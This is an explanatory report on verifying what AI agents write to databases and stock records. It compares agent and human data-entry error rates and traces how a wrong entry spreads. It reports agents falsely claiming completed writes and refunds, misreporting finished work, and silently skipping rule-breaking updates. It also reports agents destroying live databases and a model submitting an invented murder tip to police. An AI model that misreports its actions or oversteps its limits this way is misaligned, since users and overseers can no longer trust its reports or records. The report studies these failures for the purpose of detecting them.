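# Checking what AI agents write to databases, inventories and records

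## What an agent changes when it writes to a record

An AI agent is a computer program built around a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems with some autonomy that observe their surroundings, act on them and use tools to reach a goal. Businesses now connect agents to stock systems, ledgers, customer files and patient records. These are *persistent records*, meaning stored data that outlasts the task that created it and is later read by other people or programs. A *write* is any action that creates, changes or deletes something in a persistent record.

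A language model by itself only produces text. To look something up or change it, the model needs tools, which are functions that another program runs at the model's request. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Tools that change things grew from 27% of all tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures reflect what people installed rather than what their agents did. About nine in ten downloads were for software development, and tools for stock tables and ledgers still made up only a small share.

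All the tools in that count follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. A developer publishes each tool with a name, a description and a list of the arguments it accepts. The model picks a tool, fills in the arguments and gets back a result or an error message. The standard recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a call. By default, a tool whose developer declares nothing about its effects counts as one that may change or destroy data. A result without an error flag also counts as a success by default, but this means only that the program ran the request it received, which may itself have been wrong.

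A single write often rests on several earlier reads. In one of the 420 simulated office tasks in *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), agents had to turn on an out-of-office message for the head of the design department. The reference solution finds the department, then its head, then that person's email accounts, and then changes a setting. If the second lookup returns the wrong employee, the last call can still change the wrong person's account without an error. Agents in that test could reach the data only through narrow tools. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) points out that agents elsewhere increasingly send commands straight to the database, often from code they generate for one task and then discard.

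### A wrong answer and a wrong write

In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a tax agent to explain how writing to records differs from reading them. If the agent only reads a company's accounts to estimate last quarter's revenue, a mistake produces a wrong estimate. If it also reconciles the accounts and files the return, it changes the books, overwrites earlier filings and submits a legally binding document, so the same mistake can lead to a penalty or a lawsuit.

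The wrong estimate at least reaches a person who asked for it, knows that a machine produced it and can ask how. A value in a table lacks that context. A pharmacist who looks up a stock figure usually cannot tell whether a colleague counted the shelf or an agent misread a document, and a program that reads the figure simply uses it. Kaffes warns in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that hours or days may pass before anyone notices a mistake, and advises organisations to log what changed, when, which agent changed it and who relied on the change next.

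Tracing who used a value after an agent changed it is hard. Clinical trials keep an audit trail, which a glossary from the Global Health Training Centre describes as a log of who entered or changed a value, when and, where applicable, why. The log doesn't show who read the value afterwards. DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory where Kaffes and Ang work, finds the same gap in ordinary database safeguards. Access control determines who may access data, and integrity constraints determine what the database will store, but neither governs how anyone uses the data later.

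A clerk's typing error also persists, and colleagues rely on it just the same. But an agent can make entries much faster than a clerk, and quite possibly no person has looked at the source document for any of them.

### The path of one write

Such an agent could plausibly work in a hospital pharmacy. Technicians at Texas Children's, a health system in Houston, used to count stock by hand at 13 satellite pharmacies, and according to Becker's Hospital Review the pharmacy sometimes did not know what it had on hand. Pharmacy Times' *Building the Autonomous Pharmacy* (2026) describes a white paper that proposes agentic AI as an alternative to this kind of manual work.

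In an invented example, a hospital pharmacy uses an agent to read wholesalers' delivery notes and update its stock table, which has one row for each drug and strength and gives the quantity in vials. Every night a reorder program orders any drug that the table shows below its minimum. Pharmacists and nurses use the same table to check whether a drug is in stock. One morning a note for the antibiotic ceftriaxone 1 g lists 20 boxes ordered and 12 delivered, with 10 vials in each box. The table shows 40 vials, and the minimum is 200. The agent should add 120 vials, for a total of 160, and the reorder program should then order more.

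The delivery note is the *source*, the document, measurement or message that a recorded value comes from. A source can be wrong. If the driver unloaded only 11 boxes, a perfect copy of the note still produces a wrong stock figure, and only someone who counts the boxes will find the error.

Next the agent reads the note, which may be a poor scan on which 12 looks like 72. Then it interprets the note. It has to use the delivered column, not the ordered one, convert boxes into vials, and match the wholesaler's product name to a row in the table. Suppose it uses the ordered column by mistake and gets 200 vials. One check on both steps is *double entry*, in which the same data is entered twice independently, someone compares the two entries, and a third party settles any differences.

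The agent has now proposed a change, a tool call that would add 200 vials to the ceftriaxone row. The table hasn't changed yet, so a mistake is easiest to stop at this point. An *edit check* is a fixed rule that a program applies to a value as someone enters it, such as a permitted range. A rule that refuses deliveries of more than 1,000 vials would allow this one. A *reviewer model* is a second AI model that judges an agent's proposed or completed actions, and a pharmacist can do the same job. The model and the pharmacist both need time, which *staging* provides by holding a proposed write apart from the live record until it has passed its checks.

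The *commit* is the moment a write takes effect and becomes visible to others. The database can apply its own rules at the commit, which *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* calls the last point at which a rule-breaking write can be stopped with certainty. The write for our 200 vials breaks no rule, so it goes through and the table now shows 240.

After the commit, the agent can still read the record back to check that the write took effect as intended. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents that carried over out-of-date experience of how to use a tool. Of 184 runs that wrote in the old way and did not read the result back, 183 failed, while 94 of the 97 runs that made the same mistake but did read it back succeeded. The runs were not assigned to read back or not, so the agents that did may have been more careful in other ways too, but the gap is very large. Reading back would not help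 the pharmacy, because the agent meant to add 200 vials and the record would show that it had.

Somebody has to go back to the delivery note to catch that mistake. *Source data verification* (SDV) means comparing recorded values with the source, item by item. This takes a lot of labour, so many organisations prefer *risk-based monitoring*, which concentrates checks on the data and sites where an error is most likely or would matter most.

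If nobody catches the error by evening, the reorder program reads 240, finds it above the minimum and orders nothing. A *rollback* restores a record to its state before a write. After this later use of the record, a rollback can restore the original count of 40 vials, but it cannot place the order missed last night. If nobody can erase the original write, the remedy is a *compensating write*, a new write that offsets it as a refund offsets a payment.

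### Four kinds of failure

The ceftriaxone entry is a wrong value in the right place. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) counted such errors in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using a puzzle-like test in which agents query tools to work out what belongs in each square of a grid, such as a meal in a weekly plan. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished, the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed as set. The test's difficulty is adjustable, so this share doesn't indicate how often such errors occur in stock-keeping, but it does show that a receipt doesn't prove the value is correct.

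An agent can also write to the wrong record. If it adds the correct 120 vials to the row for ceftriaxone 2 g, that row is now too high and the row that should have received them is too low. Both numbers are ordinary, so no range rule would reject them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from programming. A coding agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done." But it had put the work on a new branch in the main repository, while the request that people were reviewing tracked a different branch in a contributor's own copy, and the tests did not check where the work went.

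A missing write that the agent reports as done is harder to find, since the record contains nothing to inspect. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied simulated customer-service conversations. In one example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that isn't in the database. Among conversations that failed, 45% in the airline setting and 47% in the retail setting ended with a false claim of this kind. The share was 3% in the telecom setting, where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently. Advani cautions that more settings of this type would be needed to show that the independent check caused the difference.

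Sometimes an agent reports a write even though it has evidence that the write did not happen. *HINTBench* (2026) lists the case of an agent that tells the user an order has been submitted when it is still a draft. In other cases the agent gets no warning. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* had two models write database updates that were subject to rules. In 40 of 60 trials, the models attached a condition to the command so that it would do nothing if it would break a rule. A database normally returns no error for a command that changes nothing, and an agent that takes this for success will report a write that never happened.

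The remaining failure is destruction of data, where the agent deletes rows or whole tables it should have kept. Several companies have lost live databases this way since July 2025. In the pharmacy, an agent told to clear out expired batches might also delete the batch history, and nobody could then trace a batch that the manufacturer recalls. Destruction can begin as a write to the wrong place. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small open-weight models maintenance tasks on nine database systems. On one of these, Valkey, 57 trials under default permissions ended in permanent loss, and in 23 of them a command meant for the test data emptied the live data instead. The researchers had chosen a layout in which every connection opened on the live data unless the agent switched. Across all the systems, in at least 20% of the trials that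 caused damage, the agents left no usable account of what they had done, mostly because they ran out of turns before reporting.

### Counting errors and alarms

The *error rate* is the number of wrong values divided by the number of values inspected. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) takes this definition from the professional guidelines for clinical data managers. Researchers often state the rate per 10,000 fields, where a field is one box on a form or one cell in a table. A check's *detection rate* is the share of wrong writes that it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of correct writes that it flags.

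In an invented example, the pharmacy's agent makes 10,000 stock entries, each with a single quantity, and every entry goes through a check. Staff then verify all the entries by hand to find out which are correct.

| | Check flags it | Check passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct entries | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The error rate is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The detection rate is 80 out of 100 wrong entries, or 80%, and the false alarm rate is 198 out of 9,900 correct entries, or 2%. Because there are far more correct entries than wrong ones, most of the 278 flags are false alarms. The share of false alarms rises as the agent makes fewer errors. With only 10 wrong entries in 10,000 and the same check, a pharmacist would face 8 real errors among roughly 208 flags, or one in 26.

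Published error rates also depend on how people count errors, and Garza and colleagues note that differences in counting alone can change a rate by a factor of two or more. If a stock entry consists of drug, strength, batch, expiry date and quantity, one wrong quantity can be counted as one error in one entry or one error in five values. Missing writes are especially easy to overlook, because sampling the agent's entries will never turn up one it failed to make. To find those, the inspector has to start from the delivery notes and look for the matching entries.

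### Why clinical trials measured data errors

Clinical trials have dealt with this kind of copying for decades. Their central document is the case report form. ACRP's *Case Report Form (CRF)* quotes the international guideline for trials, under which the form records the protocol-required information that the investigator reports to the sponsor about each participant. UNC's *Case Report Form (CRF)* notes that the form is not normally a source unless it is the first place where someone records the data. Typically, a staff member copies a blood pressure reading from the patient's medical record to the form, and the value then goes into a database. The pharmacy's agent does much the same with a delivery note. The guideline also covers data with no human author. ACRP's *Data Acquisition Tool (DAT)* lists sensors and transfers between computer systems among the possible originators.

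Trials had good reason to measure their errors, because decisions about whether treatments are safe and effective depend on the data. Garza and colleagues found that errors in copying from medical records were frequent enough to affect such decisions, and that a trial might need more participants to make up for them. The 93 papers they gathered, published between 1978 and 2008, reported error rates from 2 to 2,784 per 10,000 fields. Even so, they say that little work on data quality has been published, partly because some researchers regard the subject as clerical.

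A pharmacy needs a somewhat stricter standard than the one trials apply. The US Institute of Medicine defines good data as data that "support the same conclusions as error free data", which allows for some mistakes. A trial draws its conclusions from many participants, so a few scattered errors may not change the result. The reorder program acts on a single figure for ceftriaxone, with no other figures to offset an error in it.

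## How often people and agents record the wrong thing

The best figures for how often people record a wrong value come from the trial literature. Garza and colleagues searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, for papers up to 2008 that reported an error rate or gave enough figures to calculate one. They read 124 papers in full, kept 93, and grouped the results by how the data reached the database.

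In medical record abstraction, a person finds the facts a study needs in a patient's chart and records them. Optical scanning uses software to recognise the characters or ticked boxes on a paper form. In single entry, one person types a structured form into the database, and in double entry, two people do so independently. The pooled rates below are averages across studies, with more weight given to the more precise studies. Garza and colleagues left out nine extreme results before calculating these rates.

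| Method | Pooled error rate | 95% confidence interval | Lowest and highest rates, per 10,000 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction from medical records | 6.57% | 5.51% to 7.72% | 70 to 2,784 |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 0.21% to 1.60% | 2 to 358 |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 0.24% to 0.35% | 4 to 650 |
| Double entry | 0.14% | 0.08% to 0.20% | 4 to 33 |

At these rates, 10,000 fields would contain 657 errors after abstraction, 29 after single entry and 14 after double entry. Double entry had about half the error rate of single entry, presumably because two people seldom mistype the same field in the same way. The difference between abstraction and single entry was much larger, with abstraction producing about 23 times as many errors per field.

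Abstractors make more errors than people typing in forms because their task is harder. Someone typing in a form only has to copy each value from a labelled box, while an abstractor has to find the value in a long chart, decide which of several blood pressure readings the study wants, and translate a doctor's phrase into one of the permitted answers. In some of the abstraction studies, the measured rate also includes errors in typing the result into a database, but these are so rare that nearly all of the 6.57% comes from finding and interpreting the source.

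The pharmacy's agent copies when it reads "12" from a clear delivery note, and interprets when it chooses a column, converts units or matches product names. Based on the figures for people, most of its errors will probably come from interpretation.

### How far to trust the human figures

Only eight of the 93 papers were controlled studies. Most of the others gave an error rate while reporting the results of a trial, so teams that used different methods may also have differed in how difficult their data were or how careful they were. Teams with high error rates may have been less likely to publish them. Garza and colleagues expect these biases to make the reported rates too low and the differences between methods too small.

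Differences in counting rules add to the uncertainty. Some teams count a date as wrong unless it matches exactly, while others allow a few days either way. Some include empty fields in the total, and some count a value several times if the software copies it to several places. The review of these papers had a similar problem, since extracting error counts from papers is itself a kind of abstraction. When the same person went back to a sample of the papers at least a year later, the reliability of the error counts was 85%.

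An error rate can depend heavily on which fields are counted. *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) examined data on newborns with opioid withdrawal from 30 US sites. Counting every field on the form gave an error rate of 1.04%, while counting only the fields that contained something gave 2.57%. The errors were the same in both calculations, but the first rate was lower because it also counted fields that were correctly left blank.

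Both figures are well below 6.57%. The sites had trained their abstractors, given them written instructions on where to find each item in the chart and where to look if it was missing, and had a second person re-abstract a sample of cases throughout the study. When an ambiguous instruction caused an error, the team rewrote the instruction. Because this was a comparison with older studies and not an experiment, it can't show how much each measure contributed. It does suggest that 6.57% reflects older practice, and that a well-run team can get its error rate to between 1% and 3%.

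The meta-analysis also has no data on modern electronic capture, in which hospital staff enter values directly into a web-based system that can query them immediately. It stops at 2008 because later papers often did not make clear whether a site had recorded the data on paper first. According to the meta-analysis, on-screen checks have probably lowered the abstraction rate since then, but few people have measured it. Of 12 reports on the quality of electronically captured data, only two gave an error rate that would have met the meta-analysis's criteria.

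### Models that extract data from documents

*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) compares people with language models at answering questions for a US heart registry, a national database to which hospitals report their procedures. Two certified abstractors answered the questions independently for 25 patients and then settled their differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the harder questions and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 answered the easier ones, using the same hospital's records. The researchers gave the models only the documents that abstractors considered relevant to each question.

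The model gave exactly the answer the abstractors had agreed on for 87% of 4,214 questions, a partly matching answer for 2% and a wrong answer for 9%. It declined to answer 1%. The two abstractors had given the same answer about 98% of the time before they settled their differences. If one of them was wrong each time they disagreed, they made mistakes on an average of about 1% of the questions each, compared with 9% for the model. This comparison favours the people, because their joint answer was the standard for judging the model, and the 1% leaves out any questions where both gave the same wrong answer.

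The model's errors followed the same pattern as the human ones. Its average accuracy was 96% on questions about whether a patient had received a drug or suffered a particular event. It got date of birth, sex, diabetes and hypertension right every time. Accuracy fell to 62% on questions about when something happened, though there were only four of these. It was 20% for the date and time of arrival. A triage note, an ambulance handover, a nursing record and a bill can each give a different time, and somebody has to work out which one belongs in the registry.

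The researchers told the model to decline when it was unsure, but it declined fewer than 5% of the timing questions. In a live system, nearly all of those wrong times would have gone into the record looking like any other value. Matheson and colleagues all work for or advise Carta Healthcare, which ran the study and employs the abstractors.

Smaller models did somewhat worse. *Who Fails Where* (2026) compared a clinical research assistant with three models run on local machines. They extracted data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a condition in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside it. Judged against an expert's labels, the research assistant got 98.40% of fields right, and the best model, gpt-oss 20b, got 86.02%. The model's accuracy also varied much more from report to report and fell below 65% on a few.

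*Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The model correctly extracted 817 of 900 values (90.8%) from breast cancer records. The reviewers found no errors in 900 values that surgeons had extracted by hand. At the pooled error rate for abstraction, about 59 would have been wrong. Surgeons working in their own specialty may well be that accurate. However, the two sets of values came from different patients, and the reviewers checked the surgeons' values against the full hospital record and the model's against a prepared extract, so the comparison is only rough.

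The same study shows why hospitals are interested despite the errors. Manual review took about 1,025 hours of physicians' time, and the model's work took about 96. Part of this difference arose because the surgeons collected 89 items per patient while the model organised 31. Physicians still spent much less time per item with the model, roughly 6 seconds compared with 30 by hand.

Many studies compare the model with what people recorded earlier, without checking those records, so some of the model's apparent errors are really human ones. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* had a model fill in trial-style forms from radiation oncologists' notes. About 84% of its entries matched the data that staff had recorded in routine work. The researchers then checked the staff's values against the notes and found that about 7.5% did not match, which is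 close to the 6.57% from the older literature. A model with perfect judgement would therefore have scored only about 92% on this test.

The same caution applies to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), which compared GPT-5 with human extraction from 536 scientific papers. GPT-5 matched the human data in 85% of free-text fields, 84% of single-choice fields and 66% of fields where several options could apply. The match was 100% on whether a paper stated the purpose of its disease model. It fell to 37% on the detailed classification of the authors' disciplines, perhaps because two people would also differ on this sort of question.

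Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested how well three models from 2024 extracted data from reports of clinical trials of sepsis treatment. The best model made no error in 92% of background items, such as a trial's design and participants, and in 81% of outcome figures, such as deaths. But a background answer counted as free of error if it had about 80% of the information, while the outcome figures had to be right. The 92% therefore can't be compared with a human error rate, and the gap between background and outcomes partly reflects the different scoring rules.

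### Copying, handwriting and omissions

When a task involves little interpretation, a model's error rate can be close to the human rates for scanning and typing. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, Pator (2026) asked models to list the drugs that synthetic patients were currently taking, using structured records that already labelled each prescription, for example as "active" or "stopped". The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, produced a perfect list for 196 of 200 patients, invented no drugs and missed an average of 0.7% of each patient's current drugs. When it received the prescriptions as a timeline instead, it produced a perfect list for only 174 patients.

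AI models still often misread handwriting. In *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 read 49 real patient forms with median accuracies of 78% and 76%. GPT-5.4 reached 89% on a measure that adjusted for formatting and included empty fields. Optical scanning in clinical trials had a pooled error rate of 0.74%, but some of the trial teams trained people in how to write on the forms, and some had staff review the scans. A pharmacy that receives handwritten notes is likely to see results closer to the 2026 figures.

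Models also leave things out more often than they make things up. Missing and incorrect values made up about nine in ten of the errors that Oami and colleagues classified, and invented values were much rarer. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* found the same in notes on patients with acute poisoning. GPT-5.1's notes contained 2.31 errors on average and physicians' notes contained 1.38, and omissions accounted for more than four-fifths of the difference. The rate of invention was about the same for both. Omissions are as hard to spot as missing writes, because a medication list doesn't show whether a drug was left out or the patient doesn't take it.

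### Agents that place orders

In all of these studies, a model filled in answers and the researchers marked them. An agent also has to enter its answers into a live system, where it can make further errors. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), one of the most widely used tests of this, sets 300 tasks in a simulated hospital record system with about a hundred patients. Some tasks only involve looking things up, while others can require the agent to change the records, such as by recording a measurement, requesting a referral or ordering a drug if a laboratory value is too low. The best model in early 2025 completed just under 70% of the tasks.

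MedAgentBench sends an agent's read requests to a real record server, but not its write requests. The test software checks only that a write request is in a readable format, then replies that the write succeeded. A grading program later judges the agent from the text of its requests. Jiang and colleagues disclose this and explain that the server takes about 90 seconds to start and that they would otherwise have to reset it after each task.

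The shortcut hides any failure that only a real server would reveal. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent a single order to two addresses on the server that comes with MedAgentBench. The server created the order at the correct address but returned an error at a more general address, which some agents had used. In the normal test an agent gets the same success message in both cases, so it lacks the information it would need to try again. Reading the record back doesn't help, because the test never adds any order to it, correct or not. The grading held up in this study, because none of the runs that passed had used an address that the server would refuse. But the test can't show how often an agent would notice and repair a rejected write, which matters a great deal in real use.

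Bellibatlu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an agent does the same thing each time it is given the same task. They took 50 tasks from the groups that can involve a write and tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to fit on one consumer graphics card. Each model ran every task five times with identical inputs at each of two *temperatures*, for 1,000 runs in total. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words.

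With Llama at a temperature of 0.7, the agent ran each of 50 tasks five times. It placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 of these tasks, it placed an order on some runs and none on others, and in most of the runs without an order it still declared itself finished. In 28, the clinical content changed, for example the code of the requested test, the recorded value or the dose. At a temperature of 0.05, where chance plays little part, orders differed in 11 of the 21 tasks with orders. Qwen was more consistent, as its orders differed in 3 of 20 such tasks at the low temperature and 10 of 20 at the high one, and their clinical content never changed.

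These are not error rates, and Bellibatlu and colleagues do not generalise them. A group counts as inconsistent if there is any difference among its five runs, so using ten runs could only raise the figure. Both models also performed poorly, passing between 18% and 31% of their runs. Neither passed any task every time while varying what it ordered. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail in different ways on different attempts, but leaves open whether strong agents are inconsistent when they succeed. Scores can also hide this variation. In 22 of Llama's 43 groups, the benchmark failed all five runs even though the orders differed.

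Larger and newer models do far better on these tasks. In *Cura 1T*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran MedAgentBench against a working server and measured success rates of 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. Actava AI, the company behind the paper, compared them with its own medical model, which scored 94.0%. Before its medical training, that model often picked the right clinical action but sent it in a form the server rejected, with a required field missing or a wrong code. Training on examples of correct writes removed most of these failures, which suggests that the format of a write is one of the easier things to fix.

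### Longer tasks with real writes

Most tasks in MedAgentBench take only a step or two. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 much longer tasks, averaging 27 tool calls each, built from real cases in which a family doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The agent has to find the relevant history, reach a judgement, place orders and write a note. It writes to a real record server, and a program then checks whether the right orders exist there. The 100 tasks have 670 checkpoints in total, and an agent passes a task only if it passes every checkpoint in it.

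GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 31.7%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, reached 18.7%. The most common cause of failure was clinical reasoning, where agents typically got the general idea right but missed a detail such as a dose or a monitoring plan.

For GPT-5.5, about a fifth of the failed checkpoints concerned the orders themselves. The main problem was missing writes, where the agent described the correct order in its note but never created it. A doctor who reads such a note will assume that the patient is getting a scan, for example, when the radiology department has no request for one. MedAgentBench could not have shown which orders reached the record, because no order in that benchmark ever does.

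### Which rates can be compared

The human error rate of 6.57% is the share of individual values that were wrong, so it isn't directly comparable to the 6.3% task failure rate implied by Claude Opus 4.8's score on MedAgentBench. A task can involve many values, or none if it only asks for a lookup, and one mistake is enough to fail it.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a person abstracts a form with 20 fields and has an independent 6.57% chance of getting each one wrong. The chance that the whole form is correct is 0.9343^20, or about 26%, which would be that person's success rate on an agent benchmark. A typist with an error rate of 0.29% would score 94% on the same form.

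The calculation also works in reverse, from failed tasks to failed steps, though less precisely. On PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 failed 53.7% of the tasks. Each failed task contains at least one failed checkpoint, so at least 8% of the 670 checkpoints failed. If failures were independent and evenly spread, the share would be about 11%. It could be considerably higher, because an early mistake often causes later ones. This is not a field error rate, since many checkpoints judge reasoning or the quality of a note. Still, an agent can fail more than half of its tasks while getting most of the steps right.

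Field-by-field error rates for models and people can be compared if both are checked against the same reference. The heart registry study and *Who Fails Where* come closest to this. In both, people made errors on roughly 1% to 2% of fields and models on 9% to 14%. The breast cancer study reports a similar rate for its model but checks people and the model against different references. When the only reference is what staff entered earlier, as with the radiation oncology forms, the result is a rate of disagreement that includes the staff's own errors.

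Some studies' results can't be converted to a share of fields that were wrong. *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on records of 5,939 patients and reports F1 scores of around 0.8 for simple variables such as tumour grade. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the true answers that it finds, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 20% of fields were wrong. The poisoning study counts errors per note, and a note has no fixed number of fields to divide by.

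Studies of the newest models have so far mostly measured task success. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents 75 medical tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% of them, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed 50.7%. Many of the tasks involve interpreting scans or tissue samples, and some combine several questions and require every answer to be right, so these scores are a poor measure of how often the models would enter a wrong quantity. The field-by-field studies above all used older models, and the newer ones may well have error rates below the 9% to 14% measured in those studies.

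Task scores also depend on the judge. *CHI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on administrative work for health insurers, such as deciding whether a treatment needs prior approval. Its best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, completed 28.0% of the tasks according to one AI judge and 21.8% when a different model judged the same work. Trial researchers had the same trouble with dates and empty fields.

Entering printed, clearly laid out delivery notes into a stock table is closer to copying than to reading a medical chart, so an agent error rate of about 1% is plausible. If product names are inconsistent or units vary, 10% is possible, judging by the medical results. That range, from 100 to 1,000 wrong entries in every 10,000, is too wide for deciding what checks to buy. The pharmacy can narrow it by comparing a few hundred of its own entries with the notes. If 20 out of 400 are wrong, the true rate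 is probably between 3% and 7%.

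## How a wrong entry spreads

The damage a wrong stock entry does depends on how the entry is used. The error does no harm if nobody uses the row before the next stock count corrects it, but it can leave patients without treatment if a program orders drugs based on that row every night. Each case counts as one error in the error rate, so the rate is a poor guide to damage without some idea of what happens to a value after the commit.

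People or programs often read the wrong value and act on it. They may also copy it into other records, or compute totals and forecasts from it. It can trigger an automatic action, such as an order or a payment. Later agents may take the wrong value as fact.

### A delivery of 10 entered as 100

The invented pharmacy also stocks meropenem, another antibiotic, and dispenses 5 vials of it a day. One morning it has 50 vials on the shelf when the last 10 vials of an earlier order arrive. The agent reads the 10 as 100, so the table shows 150 vials when the shelf holds 60. The minimum stock is ten days' use, currently 50 vials. A forecasting program recalculates it every night from the average number of vials dispensed per day over the past 14 days.

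| End of day | Vials on the shelf | Vials in the table | Average daily use | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 135 | 5.0 | 50 |
| 12 | 0 | 90 | 5.0 | 50 |
| 19 | 0 | 90 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 26 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

On the third night, the meropenem on the shelf is below the minimum, but the reorder program reads 135 in the table and orders nothing. Nine days later the shelf is empty. There is no meropenem left to dispense, so the figure in the table stays at 90. That is above the minimum, so the program will never reorder unless someone corrects the row.

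Staff will notice an empty shelf, but they may borrow vials from another hospital without correcting the table. Then the forecast goes wrong too, because the program treats a day when the pharmacy had none of the drug to give the same as a day when no patient needed it. By day 19 its estimate of demand has halved, and by day 26 it is zero. If a pharmacist then corrects the count to 0, the program still orders nothing, because 0 is not below a minimum of 0.

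Suppose the hospital asks a second agent on day 19 to look for overstocked drugs. The agent finds 90 vials recorded and an average use of 2.5 a day, which is enough for 36 days, so it may recommend buying less. Both figures are wrong because of the same misread delivery note, though they seem to support each other. The purchasing department may also have copied the figure of 150 into a monthly report. Correcting the stock table changes neither the report nor the 14-day average, so the hospital has to correct each of them separately.

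### Uses per day and days until detection

A simple model of the harm needs only a few quantities. Let *u* be the number of times a day that people or programs use the wrong value, and *D* the number of days until someone detects and corrects it. They then use it *u* × *D* times in total. Some of those uses would have turned out the same with the right value. If *m* is the share that would have turned out differently, the number of harmful uses is

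*H* = *m* × *u* × *D*.

With 20 uses a day, 12 days until detection and one use in ten affected, *H* is 24. If a nurse only checks whether the pharmacy has any meropenem, *m* is zero for the first 12 days because the drug is in stock. After that, every such check gives the wrong answer.

When harm builds up steadily, it depends on the number of errors multiplied by the time taken to find them, so finding errors in half the time prevents as much harm as making half as many. This doesn't hold when a single use of an entry causes nearly all the damage, as when an agent enters a $1,000 invoice as $10,000 and a program pays it that night. Finding that mistake after a week instead of a month helps only if the money is easier to recover. Entries like these have to be checked before they are committed.

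A delay in correcting a wrong entry does more harm when the entry is being copied. Suppose a program puts the wrong value into a new report every day, and people consult each report 5 times a day from then on. After *D* days they have consulted the reports about 5 × *D*²/2 times, which is 250 times after 10 days and 2,250 times after 30, so tripling the delay multiplies the number of uses by nine.

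People also discover errors by using a value, so *D* partly depends on *u*. If each use has a chance *q* of exposing the error, the wrong value is used 1/*q* times on average, including the use that exposes it. When *q* is 1%, that is 100 uses, which takes 5 days at 20 uses a day and 100 days at one use a day. A frequently used record therefore gets corrected sooner, but its wrong value is used about as many times before then.

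For most programs *q* is zero, so a wrong value that only programs read lasts until the next scheduled check. In a pharmacy that counts its stock every 30 days, that is 15 days on average.

### Errors that stay hidden

People usually discover a wrong value when they compare it with something independent of the record, such as a shelf, a patient or a bank statement. How soon this happens depends partly on whether the value is too high or too low. If the agent had entered a delivery of 100 as 10, the reorder program would have bought too much, and a pharmacist would have noticed the crowded shelf. The extra stock would have cost money and some vials might have expired, but no patient would have gone without. When the recorded stock is too high, the error may go unnoticed until someone needs a drug that isn't there.

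Other errors prevent the events that would expose them. If a patient's record wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, doctors prescribe something else, and nobody finds out that the patient tolerates penicillin. If the record omits a real allergy, the first dose may reveal the mistake. The error in the meropenem forecast is like the false allergy. Once the program sets the minimum too low, the pharmacy buys less and runs out more often, so it dispenses less, and the low dispensing figures seem to confirm the forecast.

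A false murder tip lasted for weeks because nothing in the record contradicted it. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and performed them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and, on 18 July, filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms.

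Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model had submitted the tip, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Until then, they had not known that a model had invented the tip, because their record contained a plausible statement from an apparent witness and the evidence that it was false was in Anthropic's logs.

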